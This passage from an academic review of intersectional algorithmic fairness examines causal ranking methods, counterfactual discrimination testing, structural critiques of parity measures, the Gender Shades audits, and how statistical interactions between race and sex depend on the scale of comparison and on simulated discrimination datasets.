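X = f(sex, race) + individual part

Y = g(X, sex, race) + individual part

Both equations can include an interaction between race and sex. The method estimates the equations from data and calculates each person's individual parts, which are what the equations leave unexplained. It then recalculates each person's score as if everyone belonged to the same intersecting group, usually the most disadvantaged, while keeping their individual parts unchanged. It recalculates X too, unless the mediator is resolving, in which case each person keeps their actual value of X. It then ranks people by the new scores.

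Yang and colleagues tried this on 2,000 invented applicants to a moving company. Being a man adds 1 to lifting strength, and each unit of strength adds 0.8 to the score. The employer also favours men directly by 0.12 and white applicants by 0.08. If we recalculate everyone's score as though they were Black women, using these true values, the method deducts a fixed number of points from each group:

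| Group | Deduction if strength is resolving | Deduction if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| White women | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Black women | 0 | 0 |

In a linear model like this one, the method amounts to a points adjustment for each intersecting group, and the causal model determines its size. The moral decision about lifting strength affects the adjustment far more than the direct discrimination does, because it raises the deduction for white men fivefold. The method allows for interactions, but its main example doesn't test this because the effects in it are purely additive.

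White men made up 40 percent of the applicants but held 62 to 64 percent of the top places in the original ranking. Yang and colleagues treated strength as resolving, since the job involves lifting. In the adjusted ranking, white men's share of the top places was slightly above their share of applicants, and Black men's was 1.5 times theirs. Women were still underrepresented because of the difference in strength. Race has no effect on strength in these data, so Black and white men should have had about the same selection rate once the method had removed the direct discrimination. The paper doesn't explain why their rates differed, which could be due to chance or to errors in the estimated equations.

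A variant of the example makes a better case for causal modelling. In it, Black applicants are slightly stronger on average, perhaps because they have more experience of similar work, but the employer still marks them down for their race. With the weights that Yang and colleagues list, the advantage from strength is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which equals the penalty. The two cancel, so an employer that discriminates by race could pass a parity test on race. A causal model can detect the penalty because it estimates the two paths separately.

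The researchers then ranked 4,162 defendants by their COMPAS risk scores, with the lowest scores first in line for release or support. When they treated the number of prior arrests, the mediator, as a product of racial discrimination and recalculated it, Black defendants took all of the first 500 places, although they made up about 69 percent of the total. The groups' shares of the first 1,000 and first 1,500 places were close to proportional. On a measure that gives more weight to the highest positions, the adjusted rankings were further from parity than the original, whether or not arrests were recalculated. Removing the estimated effects of race and sex is therefore a different aim from equalising rates, and the two can conflict.

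The original ranking ordered 15,675 people in medical records by how much care they used, and it selected Black women at the lowest rate of the four groups. The adjusted ranking raised their rate substantially and brought the four groups' rates closer together. But it lowered the total original score of the people selected by 14 to 19 percent, compared with 3 to 10 percent for COMPAS. That loss is hard to interpret because it is calculated from the original scores, which the method assumes are unfair.

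The method needs people's race and sex at the time of the decision as well as during training. Yang and colleagues trained a ranking program on adjusted moving-company data, treating strength as non-resolving, then gave it new applicants. Its average precision, a measure of how reliably it placed the right people near the top, was 91 percent when they also adjusted the new applicants' data and 27 percent when they did not. Employers and banks may be unable to make that adjustment, because many decision systems are not allowed to use protected attributes as inputs.

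Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their causal assumptions are generally untestable, including the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the score. They also argue that anyone who wants to call a mediator resolving should bear the burden of proof, because that choice reduces the correction. At GM, the company and the union would have had to justify using seniority, instead of the women having to prove it illegitimate.

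### Testing each ground or the combination

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses a causal model to examine individual complaints. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns $35,000. The usual test compares her with men who earn about the same. But if being a woman has lowered her salary, this comparison has the same problem as comparing people of equal seniority. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use the model to estimate what she would have earned as a man, which is $50,796 in their example. They then compare the refusal rate among women like her with the rate among men like this imagined counterpart.

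The method was tested on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, including 1,712 women. With 15 people in each comparison group, it flagged 288 women as possible victims of discrimination, while the usual test flagged 55. The simulation was designed so that being a woman lowered salary and savings. The result therefore shows that the method can find such a bias when the causal model is right, but it can't show how often real banks discriminate.

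They compared two tests for discrimination against people with several protected attributes. The test for multiple discrimination requires evidence on each ground separately, while the test for intersectional discrimination requires evidence only for the combination. They took American data on 21,790 law school applicants, invented an admission rule based on grades and test scores, and looked for non-white women whom it might have harmed. With groups of 15, only 8 women were flagged by both the test for race and the separate test for sex. A single test of the combination flagged 130 women, including those 8.

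Alvarez and Ruggieri present this as the first evidence for the concern that the law's focus on separate grounds misses intersectional discrimination. The average rejection rates for the women flagged only by the combined test suggest a narrower conclusion:

| Test | Applicants like her | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex alone | 96% | 94% |
| Race alone | 93% | 23% |
| Race and sex combined | 93% | 1% |

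Race accounts for most of the difference for these women, and Alvarez and Ruggieri call it the dominant attribute. The women fail the stricter standard because the sex test shows almost no difference. The experiment is good evidence that women with a strong claim on one ground can lose if they must prove both, but weak evidence of a harm specific to non-white women. The combined test compared them with everyone else, including white women and white men, so a large effect of race alone could produce a similar result.

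The method also depends on the causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the people involved in a dispute to agree on. They accept that there may be no true model to discover, and that several could fit the same data. A bank and a rejected applicant have opposite interests in how large an effect the model gives sex on salary, so they may struggle to agree. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) tackles a related problem, using formal logic to check an opaque classifier for bias on one attribute, such as gender, or on gender and marital status together. Its rules make the assumed causal relations among the features explicit, but somebody still has to supply those assumptions.

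### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

All these methods change a person's race or sex in the model and let some consequences follow while blocking others. They work only if the graph is modular, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without altering the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories do not meet this condition.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, but a graph might draw arrows to them from "Catholic", as though being Catholic caused both. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular graph would still treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the relation between Catholicism and its practices constitutive, like the relation between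 a water molecule and its atoms. Removing a hydrogen atom does not show how water behaves without it, because what remains is no longer water.

They make the same argument about sex. In the Berkeley graph, department choice is an effect of sex. In their view, part of what sex means as a social status is that people see mathematics as a male subject and more men apply to study it. An analyst who asks how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men is describing a society where sex means something else. The answer may be of little help in judging whether Berkeley discriminates in our society.

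Their example of attached earlobes shows why the social meaning matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But this isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect people's prospects elsewhere. If schools and employers began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. The direct effect isolated in Pearl's graph is therefore morally important because of the patterns that the graph sets aside as indirect.

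In the GM case, the objection is that part of being a Black woman in St. Louis in the 1960s was being someone employers would not put on a production line. Imagining Black women with white men's seniority removes part of the status that the analysis is meant to study. This is a serious problem for any definition of discrimination as the direct effect of race and sex, which would be zero at GM.

The objection is weaker against claims about particular people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, each of the five women needed to show only that GM would have hired her in 1966 if it had considered her application fairly. She could show this without supposing a world in which race and sex have different meanings.

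### Making perceptions or practices the cause

Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that causal models can change a person's other attributes along with their sex instead of holding everything else equal, an advantage they say the critics overlook. This answers a complaint about comparing women with men on the same salary, but not the objection to modularity, because their model still treats salary as a separate effect of sex and assumes that the other equations stay the same.

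Another reply treats the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can change the race that an employer sees on an application. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, traces this approach to Greiner and Rubin, who defined the effect as the difference in how one decision-maker would respond to two people of different races. The approach works for decisions that depend on perceived identity. It would have been useful for studying GM's hiring in 1966, but changing the race shown on personnel files in 1974 would not have changed who was laid off, because layoffs depended only on hire dates.

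Leavitt goes further and rejects an assumption shared by many experimenters and their critics, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Take a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. One comparison uses a Black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another uses a Black suspect arrested in Brownsville and a white suspect arrested on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side. If y(r, v) is the prosecutor's response to a suspect of race r whose other features are v, both comparisons have the form

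effect = y(Black, v) − y(white, v′)

In the first comparison v and v′ are the same, and in the second they differ in ways typical of each group. Leavitt shows that one randomised experiment can estimate both effects, and argues that the choice between them depends on what the researcher thinks a racial category is.

The choice can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate. The effect was indistinguishable from zero when other features were held equal, but positive when they varied as they typically do between the groups. Similarly, the GM layoffs show no gap between workers of equal seniority, but a gap of 75 points when each group keeps its own hiring dates.

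This is a strong reply to the claim that causal methods must reduce a category to a label. It also avoids some of the trouble with modularity, because it compares whole bundles of features without having to divide the result between paths. But it assumes that membership of a racial category, which Leavitt bases on actual or presumed descent, stays fixed while the other features vary. And like the decision-maker approach, it measures a response to differences that already exist, so it can't explain why Black suspects are more likely to be arrested in Brownsville, or why Black women at GM had less seniority.

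To model how a disadvantage was caused, an analyst has to treat an institution or a practice as the cause. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that causal fairness research has concentrated on the effects of a protected attribute and should explicitly model people's surroundings as well. It emphasises that these surroundings, or social determinants, often correlate with attributes such as race but are not features of any one individual. In a causal graph that includes them, an analyst can intervene on a school's admissions policy or a company's hiring rule and leave people's race and sex unchanged.

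GM's refusal to hire Black women for production work fits this approach well. The company could have ended the practice earlier, and an analyst can ask what would have happened if it had done so in 1965 without imagining a Black woman as a white man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could still say that enough changes of this kind would alter what it means to be a Black woman, but one plant's hiring policy is a small part of that meaning. The harder problem is finding the evidence to estimate the policy's effect. An analyst would need records of applications and refusals from the 1960s, and some way to count the women who never applied because they knew GM would turn them away.

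## The case that group statistics cannot show how disadvantage is produced

An analyst who puts GM's hiring policy into a causal graph includes an institution in the analysis. Many scholars of intersectionality complain that most statistical work leaves institutions out and only measures gaps between groups defined by people's attributes. They want a structural account, which would explain group disadvantage by institutions, laws and practices instead of by attributes of individuals. The philosopher Youjin Kong turned this complaint into an argument against parity measures.

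### From crossing categories to crossing systems

Set out in steps, Kong's argument runs as follows:

1. On the usual view in computer science, intersectional fairness means parity across all intersecting groups.
2. Intersectionality theory is mainly about how systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together. Being Black or a woman matters because of those systems.
3. An algorithm can satisfy the usual view without anyone examining those systems.
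4. The usual view therefore leaves out the central subject of the theory it borrows from.
5. It also diverts attention from that subject, because it suggests that defining finer groups and equalising their rates will remove the bias.

She has good support for the second step. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists, wrote in 1977 about "interlocking" systems of racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression. Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence described services designed around white middle-class women. Many women of colour could not leave abusive partners because of poverty, childcare, biased employers and a lack of translated information. Kong thinks that merely sorting these women into finer groups would not have helped them.

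A computer scientist could accept the first four steps and stop using the word "intersectional". Kearns and colleagues already use the name "subgroup fairness" for their standard. The argument is an objection to parity measures themselves only if the fifth step holds, and that step does not follow from the fourth. A thermometer reading does not show what caused a fever, but it prompts doctors to look for the cause. A measure diverts attention from causes only if the people who use it investigate causes less than they otherwise would.

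A company that can advertise its product as fair once four rates match has little reason to study how it collected its data. Kong quotes the computer scientists James Foulds and Shimei Pan, who wrote of reducing bias by "simply defining more fine-grained protected groups". But Foulds also led the work on differential fairness, a parity measure he and his colleagues chose because they held a structural view of society.

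The argument works better against parity as a definition of fairness than against parity as a warning sign. Someone who accepts the definition has nothing left to investigate once the rates are equal, whereas someone who uses a gap as a warning has a reason to start. (Kong also argues that parity leads either to endless splitting of groups or to an arbitrary choice of them, and that equal rates are not the same as fairness, but these objections don't depend on the claim about diversion.)

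### What Gender Shades measured

Kong's main example is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which reported error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. She describes it as a study of face recognition software that failed to recognise Black women, but both parts of that description are inaccurate.

The software performed gender classification, labelling photographs of faces as male or female. A high error rate on this task does not establish a high error rate on face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the faces by skin type rather than race because people in one racial category can look very different, and because the categories vary between countries and over time. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each face's final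 type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They also noted that default camera settings suit lighter skin.

Kong also makes a smaller error, giving the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as 0.3 percent when it was 0.8 percent. The difference matters for one of the three companies. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that this company's software was most accurate for darker-skinned men. In that system, darker skin therefore did not reduce accuracy among men, but it greatly reduced accuracy among women.

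Kong traces the errors back through three stages, in which most of the people involved are just doing their jobs. The datasets contained few images of Black women, so the software had little opportunity to learn from them. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, often collect such images, and may have treated white and male faces as typical human faces. They also have little power. Interviews in Argentina and Venezuela showed that crowdworkers were underpaid and risked a ban from the platform if they did not follow instructions. Finally, technology companies employ few Black women as developers and, according to the scholar Safiya Noble, offer no jobs for experts in fields such as African American studies, so their teams are unlikely to notice what is missing from the datasets.

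The study gives figures only for the claim about datasets. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2 percent of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of IJB-A and 7.4 percent of Adience. A caption in the paper gives the 4.4 percent figure for Adience, but the totals by skin type show that it belongs to IJB-A. However, these are public datasets for testing software, and the companies may have trained their products on other data.

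Kong presents the crowdworkers' bias only as a possibility, and there are other explanations. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that builders of large datasets often use face-detection programs to choose images, so any group the detector misses will also be missing from the dataset. A structural account could include this too, but the remedy would be a better detector rather than better conditions for crowdworkers.

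### What happened after the gap became public

Other researchers soon began looking for causes. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) noted that earlier studies had not done so, and tested how much different features, including hair, affected the result. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cited a finding that skin type itself had little effect, but still described the causes as poorly understood. More balanced training data may not be enough to remove the disparities. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cited a Pew Research Center experiment in which every model was more accurate for one gender, even though each had trained on equal numbers of images of women and men.

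The companies also responded. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender.

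This history is evidence against the claim that measuring a gap diverts attention from its causes. It also weakens the claim that the gap could not close without a challenge to racism and sexism, since two of the three companies nearly eliminated it within about a year. But a lower error rate doesn't determine how people use the software. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an investigation which found that American police were more likely to stop Black people and run face recognition searches on them. Making the software equally accurate for everyone would not change that disparity.

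### How often AI researchers discuss power

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined whether researchers generally neglect structural causes. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI publications or conferences. They coded each paper for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge identify in intersectionality theory, with three or four questions per theme. A paper counted as addressing a theme if it satisfied just one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

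| Theme | One way for a paper to count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Considers combined social categories | 97% |
| Social inequality | Acknowledges its implications for inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | States social justice as a motive | 83% |
| Relationality | Discusses relations between groups or structures | 60% |
| Social context | Names the authors' own social context | 57% |
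| Power | Mentions power | 53% |

Almost every paper combined categories, but only about half mentioned power or otherwise engaged with it. Reading the theory seems to make a difference, since 14 of the 22 papers that cited intersectionality scholarship engaged with power, compared with 2 of the other 8. Stricter criteria lowered every figure, and only 7 percent of the papers satisfied all three questions on relationality.

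Ovalle and colleagues give examples of what they consider superficial uses of intersectionality. One paper combined ethnicity and marital status into a variable called "EthnicMarital" and presented this as intersectional fairness. Yang and colleagues, who developed the causal ranking method, mention power only when reviewing related work. Molina and Loiseau reasoned that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand could be called fair to an extent, but this reasoning is weak if the people it discriminates against always belong to the same small group.

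The review is good evidence that AI researchers often leave out structural causes. Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed on 83 percent of their judgments on average, although some of the other 19 papers had only one coder. The review is weaker evidence that parity measures cause the omission, because it includes no comparison with similar researchers who did not use them. It also assesses what researchers write, which may differ from what their work achieves. Ovalle and colleagues coded *Gender Shades* as treating bias as a statistical problem and citing no intersectionality scholarship, yet few papers in the field have done more to expose a disparity.

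In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), by contrast, praise *Gender Shades* for starting from the social context. They reviewed all 268 papers from two major AI ethics conferences up to 2023 that mentioned intersectionality. Judging mainly by titles and abstracts, they found that 63, fewer than a quarter, took a broader approach that included matters such as power and social context.

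They drew 206 recommendations from those 63 papers and grouped them into five themes: developers should work with other disciplines, reflect on their own position in society, share control with affected communities, analyse power, and question their data and metrics. The last theme includes asking whether to use AI for the problem at all.

Vethman and colleagues discussed drafts of the recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, and some of their comments suggest other reasons why researchers neglect structural causes. One participant said that most projects try to do as much as possible with the available data instead of asking whether the analysis will answer the question. Others said that funding sometimes requires an AI solution from the start, or that they were afraid of applying intersectionality badly. These pressures would turn researchers away from social causes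 even without parity measures. The participants were volunteers from one institute who were already interested in the subject, so their comments don't show how common these pressures are.

### Harms that leave no rates to compare

A stronger objection to parity measures is that auditing an algorithm cannot detect some disadvantages. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) applies the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, which can result from actions that are each acceptable on their own. In Young's example, a mother called Sandy becomes homeless because rents are high, the deposit is large, and she needs to live near her work in a place suitable for her children. No landlord mistreats her, so an investigator who checked each landlord's decisions separately might find nothing wrong.

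Lin and Chen focus mainly on health care, where disadvantage can begin before anyone writes an algorithm. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are similarly severe, but research funding per patient is 3.4 times as high for cystic fibrosis. Suppose developers follow the funding and build a diagnostic tool only for cystic fibrosis. The tool could have identical error rates for every intersecting group, and no test of its results would show that sickle cell patients have no tool.

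This limit applies to parity audits but not to all group statistics. We know about the funding gap because someone compared spending on two groups of patients. The auditor compared the wrong rates and needed a structural account to know which ones to compare instead.

### Ten requirements for a fuller standard

Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, try to say what a structural approach would require of people who build algorithms. They contrast formal fairness, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, with substantive fairness, which also considers the inequalities around that decision. They set out ten requirements, which the table restates with an example of each:

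| Requirement | What a development team might do |
|---|---|
| Question the neutrality of decisions | Ask who never applies, such as Black women who have learned to expect doubts about their competence |
| State the team's own position | Publish the developers' backgrounds and assumptions |
| Name the oppression | Write about racism or sexism instead of "bias" |
| Question what social categories mean | Record who defined them and let people describe themselves |
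| Do not rank oppressions | Choose categories that matter in the setting, not those with the most data |
| Map power | Trace who owns the data, and combine group figures with case studies |
| Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Follow the results over time |
| Match the system to its purpose and context | Consider solutions without AI, and withdraw harmful systems |
| Examine privilege as well as disadvantage | Check whether the model overrates advantaged groups |
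| Look for ways that algorithms can help | Search for unnoticed discrimination, such as delivery services that favour some postcodes |

Several of these would have been useful at GM. Asking who never applied would have found women like the five who sued, and mapping power would have connected the seniority agreement to the earlier exclusion. Naming the oppression is more informative when the writer also identifies the practice responsible, because a court cannot tell from the word "racism" alone whether to look at the hiring office or the union agreement.

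The rule against ranking oppressions is hard to follow consistently. Mirsch and colleagues also want a fairness assessment to start with the people whom existing data and institutions most exclude, and finding those people requires some comparison between groups. They answer that starting with a group does not mean its oppression is more fundamental than anyone else's. This distinction is reasonable, but a team with a limited budget would still have to decide whose problems to study first.

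At least four of the requirements depend on group statistics. A team cannot check whether a model overrates white men, or follow a policy's effects on different groups, without calculating figures for those groups. Mirsch and colleagues cite a labour-market programme that allocated its places fairly by the chosen criteria but left unemployment rates unchanged, because its model underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. They acknowledge that their requirements are often complicated and expensive to apply, and that researchers still need to study whether they are feasible.

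### Using categories, refusing them and asking about them

Neither Kong nor Mirsch and colleagues want to abandon social categories. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall described three approaches to these categories. An anticategorical approach rejects fixed categories on the grounds that social life is too complicated for them and that sorting people into them helps create inequality. An intracategorical approach studies a neglected group in depth, often through interviews or case studies, without taking the group's boundaries for granted. An intercategorical approach provisionally accepts existing categories in order to measure inequality between groups. McCall used this last approach to study wage inequality in American regions.

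Parity measures and MAIHDA both belong to the intercategorical approach. Crenshaw's reading of the GM case is closer to the intracategorical approach, since it follows a single group through the details of its treatment. The two approaches can support each other. The anticategorical objection is more fundamental, because it applies to any table with a row for Black women, however accurate the figures. But someone who refused to use that category would have had difficulty describing what happened in St. Louis.

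The psychologist Lisa Bowleg found a problem that arises earlier, when researchers collect data. In *When Black + Lesbian + Woman ≠ Black Lesbian Woman* (2008), she critically reviewed her own research with Black lesbians in the United States. She concluded that asking about each attribute separately encourages people to answer as if the effects simply added up. Suppose a survey asks a Black woman how often people have treated her badly because of her race, and then how often because of her sex. If a manager passed her over because he thought Black women were aggressive, she has to count the incident under one question, split it between the two or count it twice.

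An analyst can still look for an interaction in those answers, but each respondent has already separated race from sex. Neither MAIHDA nor a larger sample can undo that. The problem is much less serious for outcomes that don't depend on people's own explanations, such as blood sugar, job offers or layoffs.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of group statistics can answer that a disparity can be evidence even if it does not show how it arose. Nobody could ask why software misclassified a third of darker-skinned women until somebody had calculated the rate. Vethman and colleagues accept this point and write that the measurements in *Gender Shades* had a "signalling function". They add that the same researchers later warned against using such measurements to certify that a system is free of bias, which is consistent with treating parity as a warning sign rather than a definition of fairness.

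Evans and her colleagues, who developed MAIHDA, answer Kong more directly. They treat each intersecting group as a proxy for its members' position in systems such as racism and sexism, because health surveys seldom measure those systems themselves. They do not regard race and sex as traits that make people ill. On this view, combining the categories is a way to observe how the systems intersect.

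This interpretation discourages readers from blaming a group's poor health on its members, but it adds no information about causes. The equations and estimates would be the same if the analyst believed that the differences were genetic. A high rate of diabetes among older Black women with low incomes could result from poor medical care, stressful jobs, expensive food or all three. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs data on clinics, workplaces and food prices, or evidence of what happened when one of them changed.

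Claims about structural causes also need measurement. Kong explains the face-classification errors by pointing to the images in datasets, the choices of crowdworkers and the make-up of engineering teams. Researchers could test the role of crowdworkers' choices by varying their instructions or pay and counting the faces they collect. The people affected sometimes want better figures themselves. Vethman and colleagues describe a project in which researchers and activists jointly designed datasets and machine-learning models to record feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Official records were incomplete and out of date, which hid how systematic the violence was.

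Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness or statistics either. They call for statistical methods that "preserve unique social and historical characteristics of intersecting groups", and name Wang and colleagues' study as an example. The choice is surprising because the study's experiments used census records from a single year and included no history, and the review itself codes the study as treating bias as statistical. If that study qualifies, Ovalle and colleagues are asking only that researchers examine each group separately and not mistake a mathematical pattern for an explanation of society.

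The GM case shows why an investigator would want both kinds of evidence. The figures showed how few Black women the company had hired, and its policy of keeping women off most of the assembly line explained part of that number. Neither explained why none of the women in the cushion room were Black. To find that out, someone would have had to question the people who did the hiring.

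## What a statistical interaction shows about intersecting disadvantage

A statistical interaction between race and sex is not a safe basis for inferring whether some cause particular to Black women affects their outcomes. Many researchers look for one because they usually have only the outcomes for each group and can seldom question the people who made the decisions. These researchers infer that such a cause exists if Black women do worse than the separate effects of race and sex predict, and that none exists if the prediction is right. The interaction also depends on how the analyst compares the groups' rates.

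### One set of rates on three scales

Suppose a second employer selects 40 percent of white men, 20 percent of white women, 20 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Black women. In percentage points, being a woman lowers the selection rate by 20 and being Black lowers it by 20, so the additive prediction for Black women is zero, 10 points below their actual rate. In ratios, each attribute halves the rate, so the prediction for Black women is 40 × ½ × ½, or 10 percent, which matches their actual rate. We can also compare odds, the number selected divided by the number rejected. The odds are 0.667 for white men, 0.25 for both white women and Black men, and 0.111 for Black women.

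| Scale | Effect of each attribute | Predicted rate for Black women | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Minus 20 | 0% | 10 points higher |
| Ratios | Times 0.5 | 10% | The same |
| Odds | Times 0.375 | 8.6% | Odds 1.19 times as high |

Black women are better off than predicted on two of these scales and exactly as predicted on the other, yet they have the lowest selection rate of the four groups, a quarter of white men's. On the ratio scale, the interaction also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. It is zero for selections but large for rejections, where the rates are 60, 80, 80 and 90 percent. Each attribute multiplies the rejection rate by 4/3, so the prediction for Black women is an impossible 107 percent.

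Changing the scale does not always matter this much. The first employer selected 20 percent of Black women. The predicted rate is 35 percent using percentage points, 37.5 percent using ratios and 35.3 percent using odds, so Black women do much worse than predicted on all three scales. An analyst could remove the interaction by inventing a scale on which the drop from 45 to 20 percent is no larger than the drop from 60 to 50, but nobody would have a reason to use it. In Kearns and colleagues' toy case, no scale that preserves the order of the rates could remove the interaction, because being a woman raises the acceptance rate among white people and lowers it among Black people, and such a scale can't reverse the direction of a gap.

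Each scale suits a different question. Percentage points give the number of people who lose a job or fall ill, which is usually what a policy maker wants to know. Ratios suit a process with separate stages, each of which turns away a fixed share of a group. Odds are mainly a convenience, because predictions on the log-odds scale always convert to rates between 0 and 100 percent. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds by default, so an analyst who finds no interaction with that model may still find one in percentage points using the same data.

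### Splitting a joint disparity

An analyst can report the interaction without losing sight of the whole gap. *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of research on inequalities in mental health, does this with terms taken from the epidemiologists Jackson, Williams and VanderWeele, who proposed the following split in 2016:

joint disparity = first referent disparity + second referent disparity + excess

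The joint disparity is the gap between people with both disadvantages and people with neither. Each referent disparity is the gap between people with only one of the disadvantages and people with neither. Subtracting both referent disparities from the joint disparity leaves the excess, which is the interaction counted as extra disadvantage. For the first employer, the split is 40 = 10 + 15 + 15, so three-eighths of the gap between white men and Black women is excess. For the second, it is 30 = 20 + 20 − 10, so the excess is negative even though Black women are 30 points behind white men.

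Real data can have the second pattern. *When social identities intersect* compares stunting, or low height for age, among Muslim and Hindu children in India. The reference group is Hindu children outside the disadvantaged caste and tribal categories. For Muslim children in the Scheduled Castes, a legal category for groups once treated as untouchable, the joint disparity was 0.17 on the study's relative-risk scale. The referent disparity was 0.16 for religion and 0.17 for caste, so the excess was −0.16. Children with both disadvantages had about the same extra risk as children with only one, and a researcher who looked only for positive excesses would miss them.

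A positive excess can be just as misleading. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used census records on 10.7 million people to study exclusion from social security. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8 percent were excluded, 1.6 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects predicted. Among indigenous men with a disability, 22.1 percent were excluded, only 0.6 points more than predicted. The men had the worse outcome despite the smaller interaction because women in general were less likely to be excluded. With so many records, even differences this small are statistically significant.

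### Five simulated kinds of discrimination

If a large disparity can occur without an interaction, a parity measure and a test for interaction detect different things. Kanubala and Valera simulated known kinds of discrimination to examine how far the two diverge. They defined each kind by three quantities: the gap between women and men, the gap between Black and white applicants, and the interaction in percentage points. Single-axis discrimination has only one of the two gaps. Multiple discrimination has both gaps but no interaction. Intersectional discrimination has an interaction but neither gap. Compounded discrimination has all three.

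They then generated five datasets, each with 10,000 loan applicants. Sex and race were independent coin tosses, so each intersecting group had about 2,500 members. In the simulation, education affects income, income affects savings, and these affect the size and length of the loan an applicant requests. The bank approves an application if a score based on these features clears a threshold. Three coefficients, for sex, race and their combination, shift that threshold:

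| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the approval rates. Demographic disparity is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest. Slift is the largest log ratio between any two groups' rates, as in differential fairness, and elift is the largest log ratio between a group's rate and the average. Kearns and colleagues' subgroup violation weights each gap by the group's size.

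All four measures were near zero for the unbiased data. They were higher for the single-axis dataset and rose further for the intersectional, multiple and compounded datasets, in that order. Kanubala and Valera concluded that the measures respond more strongly to additive than to non-additive discrimination, and that audits based on them may underestimate harm that arises only at an intersection.

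Kanubala and Valera also trained a logistic regression classifier on three-quarters of each dataset and applied eight measures to its predictions for the remaining quarter. The classifier was about 94 percent accurate on every dataset. Some measures were above zero even for the unbiased data, and most were higher for the multiple and compounded datasets than for the original decisions. They took this as a sign that the classifier had amplified the bias.

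### Whether the datasets match the definitions

The intersectional dataset does not appear to meet the definition of intersectional discrimination, which requires the gaps by gender and by race both to be zero. Suppose the bank approves 40 percent of Black women and 80 percent of every other group, and the four groups are equal in size. The approval rate is then 60 percent for women and 80 percent for men, and the gap between Black and white applicants is also 20 points. An effect confined to one of four equal groups always produces a gap half its size for each attribute. Under Kanubala and Valera's own scheme, this bank's discrimination is compounded.

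The mismatch arises because "no effect of sex" has two meanings. A zero coefficient for sex means that white women fare the same as white men. The definition, however, compares all women with all men, and Black women's worse outcomes lower the women's average.

The definition is also very narrow. With four equal groups, it requires

white women's rate + Black women's rate = white men's rate + Black men's rate

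Black men's rate + Black women's rate = white men's rate + white women's rate

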